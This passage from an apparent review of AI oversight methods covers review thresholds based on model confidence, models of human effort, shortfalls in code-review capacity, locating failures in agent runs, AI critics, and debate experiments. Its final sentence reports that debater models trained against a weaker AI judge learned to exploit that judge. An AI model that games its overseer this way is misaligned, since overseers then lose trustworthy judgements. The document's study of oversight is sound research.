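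| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers that skipped review (calculated from the formula) | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated overall reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to meet the same target, and it also needed better reviewers. No reviewers took part, so the reliability estimates assume that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, which limits how high reliability can go. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers to review.

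Models with better confidence scores sometimes needed more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, but 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. When a system repeats a few confidence values, there are only a few possible thresholds for review. For Qwen, the nearest threshold that met the reliability target gave much higher reliability than required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every answer to review.

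### Does human effort grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort remains as AI takes on larger tasks. A task consists of E separate decisions. A fixed share of them, ν, is novel, which means that the AI can't predict what the person wants and the person has to specify it. Checking the results, correcting errors and dividing up the work each add a fixed average effort per decision (c_v, c_c and c_d). The total human effort is therefore

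H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

In Liang's simulations, where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable AI reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Doubling the size of the task still doubled the effort, but the simulations assume a fixed average effort per decision, so they are not evidence that effort grows this way. Liang concludes that human effort stays constant if the AI can handle everything and otherwise grows in proportion to the task.

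That conclusion depends on the novel share staying fixed. If it is always 10%, a person has to make 100 decisions in a 1,000-decision task and 1,000 in a 10,000-decision task. If the AI instead learns from the person's answers, so that the chance of needing help with the t-th decision is 1/t, the person makes only about 7 decisions in the smaller task and 10 in the larger one. If the chance falls more slowly, as 1/√t, the numbers are about 62 and 199, the kind of intermediate growth that the model rules out. Liang considers learning during a task the most likely way for the model to fail, but says that no current system shows it.

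A single instruction can also settle many decisions, as when one rounding rule applies to every invoice. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve could start a search through millions of candidates with one problem description and one verifier. Liang accepts that human effort can stay constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result, but argues that people often discover what they want only when they see a proposal. The mathematicians did revise their verifiers repeatedly, but not for every candidate.

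None of the studies Liang cites measures how human effort changes with task size. In one of them, a 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. This suggests that specifying and checking can take more time than the AI saves, but the trial can't show whether that time doubles when the task is twice as large.

### Review capacity in a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

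| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each line received even less human attention.

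Human effort did not keep pace with output. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21 to 44 a month, while active days rose only from about 14 to 15. In Liang's terms, this could be less effort per decision. Producing more changes is also different from taking on longer tasks, so the study can't show whether effort grows in proportion to a task's size.

It is also unclear whether the lost review mattered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss incidents, unreported defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

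A shortage of reviewers changes the basic rule, because an hour spent on one output delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in its model of when a check is worthwhile. In the model, the risk of error needed to justify a check rises as delays do more harm, and falls if errors do more harm or reviewers become more effective. A sensible reviewer therefore lets more through unchecked as output grows. That may be the best use of the reviewer's time, but hiring another reviewer may be better.

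### Where to look in a long task

Even a reviewer who has chosen the right task may not have time to read all of the work. Liang calculates that if each step of an agent's work succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps in a row will all succeed only 36.6% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check it every 22 steps, or every four steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

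Evenly spaced checks may come too late. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The mistake that led to failure typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

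An AI model annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 with human labels it placed the fault earlier than people had placed the decisive mistake. The two labels have slightly different definitions, so both may be right. A bigger limitation is that the study included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain plenty of conflicting evidence, and a supervisor who stopped to examine all of it could spend most of their time on false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the failures, and such a judge could be another AI.

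### AI critics

An AI critic looks for errors in another machine's work and reports them to the supervisor. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a critic for scientific problems that have no automatic test. It divides a solution into parts and proposes possible errors, from flaws in the whole approach to mistakes in single steps. A separate component then examines each proposed error repeatedly and discards those that are minor or imaginary. The design is based on the idea that confirming a specific error can be easier than finding one.

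The critic should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a limit. Suppose ten of 1,000 solutions are valid, and the critic rejects 90% of the invalid ones and 10% of the valid ones. The experts then read 108 solutions instead of 1,000, a reduction of 89%, and miss one of the ten valid solutions.

A critic can also improve the basic rule's estimate of the chance of error. Suppose the critic in the invoice example flags 70% of the faulty invoices and 5% of the correct ones. A flagged invoice then has a 22% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth about $667. An unflagged invoice has a 0.64% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth about $19. If a check costs $40, the company should check only the flagged invoices, which are about 6% of all invoices.

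Reviewers who check only what the critic flags will miss any kind of error it can't identify. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, by varying how many of the detectable errors the AI flagged and counting how many jurisdictions reached their error target.

| Share of detectable errors that AI flagged | Reviewers checked only AI flags | Reviewers also did ordinary reviews |
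|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 jurisdictions | 25 jurisdictions |
| 100% | 21 jurisdictions | 27 jurisdictions |

Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, flagging alone reached fewer jurisdictions than weaker flagging combined with ordinary reviews. The reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors mattered about as much as the AI's success at flagging them. When reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions reached fell from 21 to 17 and from 27 to 24.

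AI critics find problems that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct; the rest would waste an editor's time or mislead them. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The first AI critic added to a human panel therefore brings more new points than a second or third.

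Useful criticism may still have little effect on decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of those surveyed, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but only 13.8% said one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the submitted paper. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

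### Debate

With a single critic, the supervisor has to decide whether to believe it. Debate gives the supervisor two opposing arguments. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that an equally capable opponent would expose a false argument that the supervisor couldn't refute alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judge first chooses between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of the same AI model then each argue for one of them. In each of three rounds, both write up to 100 words without seeing what the other is writing in that round. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses again. Debate is usually compared with a single AI adviser that argues for one statement, which may be the false one, while the judge asks questions.

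Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. Carro and colleagues recount that, in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

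Later experiments tested whether debate could change people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI. Debate misled far fewer people than a single AI adviser did, but it still misled some. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after talking to a single adviser. As a share of the people who had been right at the start, that is about 13% against 36%.

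Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A single adviser left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but the adviser argued for the false statement in half the runs, so one that was usually right might have helped more. Accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

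Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save the most human attention, but the gains in accuracy from debate were unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which training models through debate with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.
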